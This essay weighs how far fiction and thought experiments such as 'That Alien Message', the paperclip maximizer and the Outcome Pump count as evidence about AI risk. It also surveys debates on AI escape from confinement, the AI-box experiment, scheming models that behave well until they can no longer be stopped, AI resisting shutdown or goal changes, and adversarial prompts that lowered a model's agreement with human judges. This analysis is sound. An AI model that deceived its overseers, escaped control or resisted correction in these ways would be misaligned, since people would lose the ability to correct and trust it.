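Suppose the claim is that advanced AI will escape its makers' control. A screenwriter who needs a villain would write about an escape with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the film should not change a viewer's estimate. A forecaster who studies the subject would write the same story with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, a ratio of 2. A reader who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

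These probabilities are made up. For a real author, the 0.3 is the hard one to estimate because it depends on what the author would have written if the claim were false. A forecaster who would have issued the same warning whatever researchers had found gives readers no more evidence than the screenwriter does.

Repeating a forecast adds less evidence than it seems to. If five such forecasters reached their conclusions independently, their ratios would multiply to 2⁵ = 32 and raise the reader's probability from 10% to about 78%. But if four of them borrowed the story from the fifth and added no judgement of their own, the reader should stay at 18%, the same as after one forecast. Selection by editors also pushes the ratio back toward 1, because a magazine that prints only alarming forecasts will print them whether or not they are right.

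### Insight without evidence

A story can give its reader a new idea even if it provides no evidence. *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (Wei Dai, 2010) calls this insight, and describes its main form as a hypothesis that a person hadn't considered but should have given more than a negligible probability. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, compared insight to a mathematical proof, which saves readers the work of finding it themselves, though in principle they could. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need insight, because it would already have considered every hypothesis. His examples came from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and included the idea that intelligence may be the ultimate power in the universe.

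The distinction explains how a person can learn from a novel without committing Yudkowsky's fallacy, but it doesn't help much in telling a good idea from a distracting one, a problem Wei Dai left as a challenge. One reader remembered feeling that *1984* had given him an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided it had made him too paranoid.

Another commenter thought people should get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, whereas a storyteller looks for a barely plausible setting that will entertain. He said this was the difference between the paperclip maximizer and *The Terminator*. People do produce the two differently, but a listener who hears only the story can't check how it was produced, so the analysis has to come with it.

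The disagreement grew sharper in May 2015, when a member whom commenters called Mark, who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays, announced that he was leaving the site. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* he complained that the essays on AI and quantum physics drew definite conclusions from thought experiments alone. He contrasted this with research on asteroids, where people built telescopes to learn the orbits, and built test ranges and fired projectiles to learn how much damage an impact would do.

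In the discussion, Mark said that "thought experiments are not evidence". He agreed that they can show people they are confused, as Einstein's did, but said it took experiments to prove Einstein right. He advised anyone impressed by a thought experiment to check for inconsistent beliefs, then for known facts they hadn't fully taken into account, and then to look for a real test. He said that a person who can't find a test should act as if they don't know which theory is true.

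A commenter named Valentine replied that bringing a hypothesis up for consideration already changes what a person believes. There are far too many hypotheses to test, so anyone who picks out a promising one has come to consider it more likely than its rivals. Valentine accepted that a thought experiment should usually change a person's beliefs much less than a real test.

Another commenter thought the early change could be the larger one. Suppose the odds against a hypothesis fall from 9,999,999 to 1 down to 99 to 1 before anyone tests it, and a test then makes them 99 to 1 in favour. The thinking before the test contributed about 17 bits of evidence and the test about 13. This is Yudkowsky's point about locating a hypothesis among its rivals, but it lends support to a story only if the writer had good grounds for choosing that hypothesis. A film can bring a hypothesis to a million people's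 attention without providing any of that early evidence.

A third commenter asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who starts at 50% should lower the estimate after reasoning that primes become rarer among larger numbers, even without looking at anything new. A random number of about that size has roughly a 7% chance of being prime, or about 17% if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Mark answered that mathematics is a special case, and that questions about the world need evidence from outside people's heads.

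By then the two sides agreed more than they seemed to. Valentine had listed cases where people failed to follow known facts to their conclusions, such as the doctors who ignored Ignaz Semmelweis's finding that hand-washing saved patients' lives. Mark said that drawing out the consequences of existing data was exactly what he favoured, which is close to Norton's account of thought experiments. They still disagreed about whether people had reached their worries about AI in this way. Valentine thought they had, by a longer chain of reasoning than Mark found sensible. Mark thought that on a subject without experimental evidence, a clever speaker could use thought experiments to make people believe almost anything. Settling the disagreement requires going through the arguments one at a time and checking what each premise rests on.

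### A message from the stars

One participant on Mark's side of the debate allowed something close to an exception. If someone believes X is impossible, a clever plan for doing X is weak evidence against that belief, even if nobody has carried it out. Either the person was wrong about X or the plan depends on a hidden false assumption, and both possibilities are worth checking.

Another participant's example was Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After about seven weeks humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to be a single frame of something like a video. The next frame arrives ten years later. From a few such frames, physicists infer a universe with five spatial dimensions, and people realize that they live in a computer simulation run by slower and duller beings.

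The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade their keepers to connect them to the aliens' internet, and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. The escape takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans are in the position of an AI that its makers have confined to an isolated computer.

Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. The participant in the 2015 debate applied the story to a different question, whether a confined AI with a shut-off switch could get out. He had thought this very unlikely, but the story led him to picture one specific kind of AI, a large group of clever people running at enormous speed, and he decided to be more cautious until he knew more. When someone asked for studies showing that people reason better after changing their minds because of fiction, he had none.

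Changing his mind was reasonable as a response to a claim about what is possible. The story describes a way this sweeping statement could be false: "A mind with little data and a narrow channel to the outside can't escape." But the humans in the story begin with mathematics, physics and evolutionary biology that they learned in a rich world of their own. An early reader objected that an AI which had seen only a few frames would have nothing to compare them with. Another reader pointed out that an AI that could read the internet would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. The first reader's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claims about how much a mind could learn from a falling apple much more than it weakens his warning about confinement.

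Turning Dennett's knobs shows what else the story depends on. The humans think about 60 billion times faster than their keepers. At 1,000 times faster, the three days would give them only about eight years, less than the wait between the first two frames. The keepers also never become suspicious, and the chemicals work. Yudkowsky wrote those events into the plot without deriving them. A commenter on *That Alien Message – The Animation*, a 2024 film version, called the story a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for the danger from AI that is vastly superhuman, has the wrong goals and faces no serious countermeasures, and each of those conditions can be varied too.

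One reader was reminded of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which scientists also receive a message from the stars but fail to decode it. Both stories could be right about what is possible, since some minds might decode some messages and others might not. Neither is evidence of how likely success is, because each author decided how the research would end. Estimating the chance that a real AI would escape requires knowing how fast it thinks, what it has already learned and what its keepers let it do, and a novelist can choose all of these to suit the plot.

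## What does the paperclip maximizer show?

The paperclip maximizer shows that a machine could, in principle, be extremely intelligent and still pursue something people consider worthless. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine, although people often retell it as a prediction.

Bostrom mentioned paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first warned readers not to assume that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, or it might have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals, so that it turns first the Earth and then more and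 more of space into paperclip factories.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moved the story into a factory. The AI's makers design it to manage production and give it the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. It converts the Earth and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips, a line that Rhizome's 2017 essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes with distaste. Most people know this version. The computer scientist Venkat Arun also starts from it in *Let's make paperclips!*, asking readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible.

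Yudkowsky, who had used paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, complained in 2022 that this version teaches the wrong lesson. In his account, nobody asks for paperclips; developers train a machine for some useful purpose, and it comes out of training with a goal that nobody chose. A universe full of tiny molecular shapes, something like paperclips, might happen to satisfy that goal best. LessWrong renamed its page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* to prevent the confusion. Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when people give a machine the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when people give it one goal and its internal processes settle on another.

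The passage people quote from the 2003 message is less specific than Yudkowsky's later account. It describes an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and adds that this seems stupid to people only because they have a full human morality. It doesn't mention how the machine acquired the goal. The original lesson therefore seems to have been the broad idea that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, and the part about training looks like a later refinement. One commenter blamed the confusion on writers repeating a single example, and argued that listeners could have worked out the general point from many different ones.

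### Writing out the premises

Written out as an argument, the story needs five premises. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for two of them and mostly assume the rest:

1. Orthogonality (argued): intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something it wants for its own sake.
2. Instrumental convergence (argued): for most final goals, a machine will do better if it has more resources, keeps running and keeps the same goal.
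3. Single-mindedness (assumed): the machine cares about nothing except its final goal and never has enough.
4. Power (mostly assumed): people can't stop it.
5. Arrival (assumed): somebody builds such a machine.

Without the premise about arrival, the argument concludes only that a machine like this would be a catastrophe if it existed.

Yudkowsky argued for orthogonality in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He described an intelligent machine as one that searches for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. If it can predict how many paperclips each action would produce, it can search for the action that produces the most, and the same kind of search would work for diamonds. Similarly, a programmer can make a chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of its scores, and it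 will still look just as many moves ahead.

His example of instrumental convergence was a traveller who uses a car only as a way to reach the airport, whether the destination is Toronto or Tokyo. Similarly, a machine whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is diamonds both have reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching them off.

Bostrom's 2003 paper explains why such a machine would protect its goal. If its goal is X, and it expects that changing the goal to Y would produce less X, it has no reason to make the change. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly for the same reason. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and noted that humans may not have one. He also recommended building superintelligence with such a goal, so he was partly proposing single-mindedness as a design.

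The assumption of single-mindedness does a lot of work. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, as the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. With *tᵢ* as the number of seconds that paperclip *i* exists:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Suppose the machine can either make a billion paperclips by cooperating with people or try to seize the Earth, which has enough mass for more than 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. If failure would leave it with none, and all paperclips last equally long, a machine with this utility would make the attempt whenever its chance of success was above 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁷ = 10⁻¹⁸.

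In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a machine whose only goal is that at least a million paperclips exist, and thought even this goal could end badly. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to build more or check again. But if cooperation already gives it a 99.9999% chance of success, and a failed attack would lose everything, attacking makes sense only if its chance of winning is even higher. The modest goal is therefore dangerous mainly in a machine that nobody can resist.

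Bostrom wrote that it was "plausible to suppose" the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and quite possibly unrivalled. He thought that even a machine that could only exchange text with its handlers might persuade them to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's 2002 AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded the person playing its guard to let him out. The experiment shows something about how people can be persuaded, though no AI took part in it.

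Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the wider argument and derive the machine's power from an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own intelligence and each improvement helps it make the next. People who tell the paperclip story in two sentences leave out this step, which needs more defence than anything about paperclips.

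### Would a clever machine be kind?

The paperclip maximizer story works best as a counterexample to the belief that anything clever enough would also be good. Because that belief covers every possible intelligent being, one coherent exception is enough to refute it.

Some philosophers would deny that the exception is coherent. They hold that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them, so a machine that destroys humanity for paperclips must have failed to understand something. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning, but he still left its motives to its designers. He assumed that a being can know what is right without caring about it. That seems plausible, since people often do, but the paperclip story can't prove it because the story presupposes it.

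Other critics make a claim about the machines people will actually build. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the idea that killing everyone is wrong. A story about a possible machine can't settle whether she is right.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* that a paperclip maximizer is unlikely because complex minds tend to have complex motives. He said this may be part of what it means to be intelligent, and that a real paperclip maximizer might spend its days writing poems about paperclips. He also described a brilliant roommate who had no interest in conquering anything and mostly lay around.

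All the complex minds Cegłowski could point to are products of evolution, and most of them grew up among others of their kind. These examples give some reason to expect mixed motives in machines that learn from humans, but much less reason to expect them in every possible machine. Mixed motives also needn't be kind. Yudkowsky has said that an uncontrolled superintelligence's goals could turn out more complicated than human goals, and that giant mechanical clocks would work as well as paperclips for his argument.

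Cegłowski is more persuasive about power. Intelligence alone doesn't give control, which also takes tools, time and cooperation. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking would have had great trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, despite being much cleverer than the cat. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were eating farmers' wheat, and failed to stop them.

But people do get cats into carriers, and they decide where most cats live and whether they breed. When Australia paid bounties for emus two years later, hunters killed tens of thousands. These examples suggest that a cleverer species can lose early contests and still end up in charge. The paperclip story leaves out how long that would take a machine and whether people could respond in the meantime.

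### Too clever to misunderstand

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the factory version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He accepts something close to orthogonality, writing that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and that being smart is different from wanting something. He uses this to argue against the fear that clever machines would want to dominate people, a fear he thinks projects the psychology of ambitious men onto computers.

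Pinker calls the paperclip story self-refuting. It assumes humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. It also assumes an AI that can rearrange matter at will but can't work out that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want to die for them. He argues that interpreting a request in context and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly leave them out.

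This is a strong objection to a story about a machine that misunderstands its orders. But Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, so he didn't think it would be unable to. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine understands what its makers wanted but has a different goal, and it uses that understanding only to predict what they will do.

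The point about testing applies to both versions. One reply is another story, from Yudkowsky's 2016 talk. He called it a fable and said it was not meant as the most likely outcome. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it does so by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it proposes injecting them with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. Later it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it can also foresee that the programmers would change its goal if they knew its plan, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

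The fable shows that a machine can pass every test and have a bad goal anyway. Pinker could accept this and still say that engineers usually catch bad designs, as they do with bridges and aircraft. Whether they would catch this one depends on whether the machine's bad goals show in its behaviour before it can hide them. Yudkowsky chose to write a story in which it can hide them in time.

### Machines called corporations

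In December 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay in BuzzFeed News called *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with Elon Musk's version of the paperclip maximizer story, in which a self-improving AI that picks strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such an AI could solve problems beyond any human and never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations already behave this way, as when a start-up pursues growth above all else and destroys its competitors.

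In Chiang's view, the imaginary AI lacks insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition and step back from it. He thought technology executives imagined superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism because they had trouble imagining anything else. He believed they had made a monster in their own image and worried about it instead of examining their own companies. The Rhizome essay expresses a similar suspicion more crudely, calling Bostrom a "court philosopher" to technology billionaires.

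Chiang may well be right about why the story appeals to the people who tell it. If so, their fear is no better as evidence than a screenwriter's choice of villain. But the premises could still be true, because even an accurate psychological account of Musk would leave open whether a machine could have great abilities and an indifferent goal.

Chiang's comparison helps the argument for orthogonality. Corporations are a real example of something very capable that can pursue profit in ways few of its employees would choose. They also have limits that the machine in the story lacks. Courts fine them, employees resign, and Bostrom denied that they are superintelligences, because they aren't integrated enough to count as single intellects. People who model AI on corporations should therefore expect trouble, but they have less reason to expect the end of the world.

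### Counting bad goals

Many people who accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible then talk as if something like it were coming. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post prompted by Yudkowsky's complaint, ends with the claim that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips and get anything other than a massacre. According to the post, current models don't behave like this in the wild because they are too stupid. The massacre is therefore a forecast about smarter models, and nothing in the story supports it.

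Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim about the literal story. When someone asked him for the odds that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four. He added that he had never considered the question before and could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

A more careful way to get from possible to likely is to put a probability on each step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His steps ran from the arrival of capable, goal-directed AI by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, with each probability assuming the earlier steps:

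0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised the total to more than 10%. The numbers are one person's judgements, but a critic can see which ones to dispute.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report the objection that such an argument depends on many conditions, and that the catastrophe would be prevented if any one of them failed. They call this incorrect because AI already causes harm and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This doesn't answer the objection, because present harms don't make a long chain of further events probable. A better reply is that a catastrophe could also happen in ways that skip some of the steps, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the risk along only one route.

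According to the counting argument, only a tiny fraction of the goals a machine could have would leave room for human beings. Unless something steers a machine toward one of those goals, it will probably end up with a different one. The argument is meant to avoid estimating the steps one by one.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, questioned this reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020. He thought the classic arguments relied too much on toy examples and abstract ideas like "goal" and "intelligence", and too little on how engineers develop real systems. Engineers don't choose at random among the conceivable versions of a technology, most of which are useless or dangerous.

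Garfinkel also separated orthogonality from a claim people often confuse with it, that a machine's abilities and goals develop independently. Intelligence and goals may be independent across all possible machines, but the process that gives a machine its abilities also shapes its goals. If developers can't train a house-cleaning robot to spare the furniture, they have a robot that can't do the job yet, rather than a competent cleaner with bad values, and they keep working on it. Garfinkel still wanted more research on AI risk, but he thought the toy cases didn't justify the confidence people placed in them, and he seems right about that.

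Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the most direct attack in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly targeted an argument about scheming that Carlsmith had examined in 2023. A scheming model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to the counting argument, far more final goals would give a model a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer.

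Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network must sort 1,024 possible inputs into two classes, and sees the right answer for half of them during training. There are 2⁵¹² ways to classify the other half, and nearly all of them are wrong about roughly half of those inputs. By that reasoning, the trained network should do no better than chance on new inputs. When the underlying rule is simple, real networks usually do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

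They concluded that counting possible goals can't predict which goals training will produce, and put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that they had counted the wrong things. If one counts the settings of a network's internal numbers, or gives simpler programs more weight, the count correctly predicts that networks learn, but it may still give schemers considerable weight. Carlsmith had also offered a looser version of the argument, in which the large number of scheming goals is only a reason to take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

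Belrose and Pope win the argument about raw counts. But refuting an argument for danger doesn't establish safety, and their figure of 0.1% needs as much support as the estimates they criticized. In his reply, Hubinger gives up the idea that all goals are equally likely, so the two sides now disagree about what training favours.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address that question in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists among the chapter's topics how natural selection differs from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors.

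Critics have pressed a different comparison, to selective breeding, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised. People who breed animals for friendliness look at the results of each round before choosing which animals to breed next, and they often get friendly animals. Evolution and selective breeding both really happened, so they are better evidence than the paperclip story. But each is still one chosen case, and a reader who hears only about evolution will come away expecting the opposite of what a reader who hears only about dogs expects.

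### Asking Gemini about paperclips

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) present a language model with the paperclip maximizer's decision. They had a model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction but including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and write questions about moments when a machine had to choose. For the paperclip question, the model must imagine that humans created it to optimize paperclip production and that it could convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips, and then judge seven possible actions.

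Given a written list of ethical rules derived from other stories in the collection, Google's Gemini rejected the two actions that put paperclips above everything else. It approved the other five, which included halting to ask its creators for guidance and finding a method that harmed nobody. The human judges made the same choices. Across the test set, the machines in the original works acted as the judges wanted 21.2% of the time. Gemini did so 79.4% of the time without the rules and 95.8% with them.

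Orthogonality is a claim about which machines are possible, so Gemini turning down a universe of paperclips doesn't undermine it. Examples of capable, kind machines don't show that a capable, unkind one is impossible. The prompt also described a character with the goal of making paperclips, rather than giving Gemini that goal. It asked what the character should do, and Gemini answered with the dispositions it already had.

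Another result from the experiment fits orthogonality rather well. When Sermanet and colleagues added adversarial instructions to the prompt, the model without the rules agreed with the human judges 23.3% of the time, and adding the rules brought agreement back up to 92.3%. With the same knowledge and reasoning ability, the model made mostly humane or mostly inhumane choices depending on a few paragraphs of text.

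The answers bear more on likelihood. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks a goal at random, because a random goal would give a model no reason to share people's judgements about paperclips. Training on human writing evidently gives models at least a great deal of knowledge about human morality. The answers are weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model that didn't care about people but knew which answer they wanted would also reject the paperclip plan. If a model that cared rejected the plan 99% of the time and one that didn't care rejected it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1, and a rejection would raise someone's credence that the model cared from 50% to about 52%.

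## What does the Outcome Pump show?

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that makes a chosen event happen without understanding anything about the person who chose it. The story about it shows how much a short description of a goal can leave out. It gives much less reason to think that a powerful machine following such a description would cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe in the story depends on settings that the author never states.

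In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother inside and nobody close enough to hear a shout. The reader's pocket holds an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user experiences only the run that isn't reset, so the outcome seems simply to happen. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before that outcome occurs.

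The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of his mother, which the pump's scanners match to the person in the building. He sets the goal as her distance from the building's centre, and the farther away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. He presses Enter and looks around for a fire engine. Then the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the centre.

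The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. The user has barely begun to reach for the button when a burning beam falls on him.

In Yudkowsky's second version, the pump's user adds a rule against explosions, which resets time whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an online attempt to word wishes so carefully that no genie could twist them. The draft rules out exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to bring out the body. Each patch blocks one event, and Yudkowsky sees no end to the patches needed.

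### Ninety-nine tails

How often an outcome survives depends on how likely it was anyway and how often the machine lets it stand:

final weight = ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin is flipped, and the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails. In 20,000 flips, about 10,000 come up heads, and the machine resets 99% of those, leaving 100. It resets 1% of the 10,000 tails, leaving 9,900. The resets change the odds from even to 99:1 in favour of tails.

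To get as much money as possible from a mysterious machine, he suggests a reset chance of 99.999999% if it produces $10 and 99.99999% if it produces $100. The chance of no reset is then 1 in 100 million for $10 and 1 in 10 million for $100, so it rises in proportion to the money.

Yudkowsky never specifies how steeply the chance of no reset rises with the mother's distance, or how likely a rescue was to begin with. Suppose that without the pump she has a 1 in 100 chance of a rescue that takes her 50 metres away, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that throws her 100 metres. These numbers are only illustrative. If the chance of no reset rises in proportion to distance, as it does with the money, the weights are:

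rescue: 1/100 × 50 = 0.5

explosion: 1/100,000 × 100 = 0.001

Rescue is 500 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion in the story becomes more likely than rescue only under a much steeper rule. If the chance of no reset rises with the *k*th power of distance, the odds of rescue against explosion are 1,000 to 2ᵏ, so *k* must be about 10 or more.

A gentle rule has a different drawback, which is that she will probably stay where she is. Suppose she has a 99% chance of remaining inside, 5 metres from the centre. The three outcomes then come out like this:

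| Chance of no reset rises with | Stays inside | Rescued | Thrown by explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 91% | 9% | 0.02% |
| distance² | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| distance⁴ | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| distance¹⁰ | about 0% | 49% | 51% |
| distance¹⁵ | about 0% | 3% | 97% |

With these numbers, a low setting leaves the mother in the fire and an extreme one blows up the house, but a wide range of settings in between usually gets her out. The example shows the danger of pushing too hard on a crude measure, but it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that no wish to the pump is safe.

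A commenter under the essay objected that rescues from burning buildings are far more common than explosions that throw people out of them, so the pump should explode the building only if the user's rule strongly favours that. The commenter suggested a rule under which the pump never resets if the mother is more than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, and otherwise resets with 99.9% probability. If the cutoff is moved to 50 metres to suit the numbers above, the pump rescues her about 91% of the time and blows her up about 0.1% of the time. The commenter concluded that only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe. An earlier reader had asked how probable a nuclear bomb or an alien abduction was compared with firefighters showing up.

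Another reader, defending the story, doubted that the ordinary probabilities applied. If physics is nearly deterministic over a few minutes, every rerun will go almost the same way, and the pump can change events only through tiny disturbances. A tiny disturbance might start a chain reaction in a gas main more easily than it could bring firefighters across town. But it might just as easily change a firefighter's mind or corrupt the pump's own sensors. A critic replied that if the machine draws its outcomes from such a bizarre distribution, the machine causes the trouble, not the wish. The defender thought a mature AI's plans might well be bizarre too. That may be true, but it needs an argument about AI. Readers could get the explosion only by adding a theory of time machines to the story's description of the pump.

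The Regret Button also works better than the story suggests. If the user manages to press it after 99 out of 100 explosions, time resets in nearly all of those runs. The button then removes about 99% of explosions, and the odds under the proportional rule improve from 500 to 1 to about 50,000 to 1. In the few explosions that remain, something stopped him from pressing it. The premises therefore come closer to requiring the falling beam than any other event in the plot, even though it looks the most contrived.

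Two readers proposed reversing the button, so that time always resets unless the user types a long password to confirm that he is satisfied. Time would then also reset if the user died. One of the readers thought the remaining dangers were a very odd kind of stroke that made the user enter the password anyway, or someone forcing him to enter it at gunpoint.

### The dog and the fugue

The more likely ways for the wish to go wrong are less dramatic. The user asked for distance from the building, so rescuers carrying out the woman's body would also satisfy the wish. If they were twice as likely to carry her out dead as alive, the pump leaves those odds unchanged. This is the loophole in Yudkowsky's draft about the rescue worker and the body, and it doesn't depend on a steep rule or a gas main. It is much better support than the explosion for his complaint that the user asked for the wrong thing.

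The user could ask for his mother to be alive, but he cares about more than that. He would rather have her back unhurt than badly burned, and he would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, though he would prefer the monster to the fire. He would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog. Yudkowsky also asks about a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her, and about the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor.

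He argues from cases like these that human values are complex. He means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce something, in this case all the judgements a person would make. A brain is finite, so the program would be finite too, but it needn't be small.

Readers can check much of this for themselves. Although the fire and the pump are fictional, readers really do prefer the firefighter to the monster, and they can try to write a rule that covers all such preferences and see how hard it is. The scenario elicits intuitions, which are good evidence here because the question is what people want.

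Yudkowsky also gives a real example of people overlooking a solution they would never choose. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their breeding. When experimenters tried it in the laboratory, they got animals that cannibalized the young, especially immature females.

His conclusion that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" is too strong for most wishes. A wish has to cover only the values affected by the outcomes the machine might produce. With a moderate setting, asking for the mother to be alive, unhurt and outside within 20 minutes would exclude most ordinary disasters, and the monster would be too improbable to appear. More values matter as the machine becomes able to bring about less probable things and as the time involved gets longer. For a machine that could reach almost any future, nearly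 all of them might matter.

Even the short wish depends on words like "unhurt", which are hard to define. One reader proposed building a genie that could act only in ways that didn't physically or mentally hurt anyone, and another asked to see that restriction written in a programming language.

### Do what I mean

The pump understands nothing, but an AI might know exactly what "unhurt" means. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that the idea of a superintelligence taking its orders literally is incoherent. His objection is much like Pinker's to the paperclip story.

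A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called Jiro concluded from the same thought that if an AI knows what people mean by "make paperclips", its makers can simply program it to make paperclips in that sense.

Other readers objected to the word "simply", arguing that a spoken request affects a machine only if someone has already programmed it to act on such requests, and that this programming is the hard part. One of them imagined an AI explaining that its makers had given it a procedure called doWhatYouMean, which didn't do what they meant.

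Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same reply at length in the September 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In its central passage, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that programmers write a young AI's goal while their understanding of human values is still imperfect. The AI may later understand those values better than they do, but it will still pursue the goal they wrote. They can't solve this by telling it to become friendly once it is smart enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and nothing in the machine would specify what they meant by it.

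Bensinger's reply answers the charge of incoherence, as Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story does. But Bensinger assumes that programmers must fix the goal before the machine understands language. Loosemore's objection is stronger against a machine that learns language first.

A commenter called Kawoomba half-jokingly suggested that order. The AI would first learn to model the world without affecting it, and only later receive the goal of doing whatever its makers would most want. Critics answered that "affecting" the world is very hard to define, and one pointed out that an AI might minimize its effects by destroying itself. Developers nonetheless built language models in roughly this order, first training networks to predict human writing and then training them to follow instructions.

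### GPT-4 and the burning building

By 2023 anyone could describe the fire to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and ask which rescue was preferable. Barnett, who went on to co-write a 2025 essay criticizing newer parables, argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. In his view, they had expected two separate difficulties, first writing down a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, which they called the value identification problem, and then getting an AI to pursue that function. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of having thought AI would never understand human values.

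Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way toward supplying the function. An AI would have to state values truthfully as well as understand them. GPT-4 gives reasonable moral judgements when asked, and it generally follows the intention behind a request instead of the literal words. People could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good, and use the answer as the measure that nobody had managed to write by hand. The password idea is similar, because its short instruction points to a judge who already has all the complicated values.

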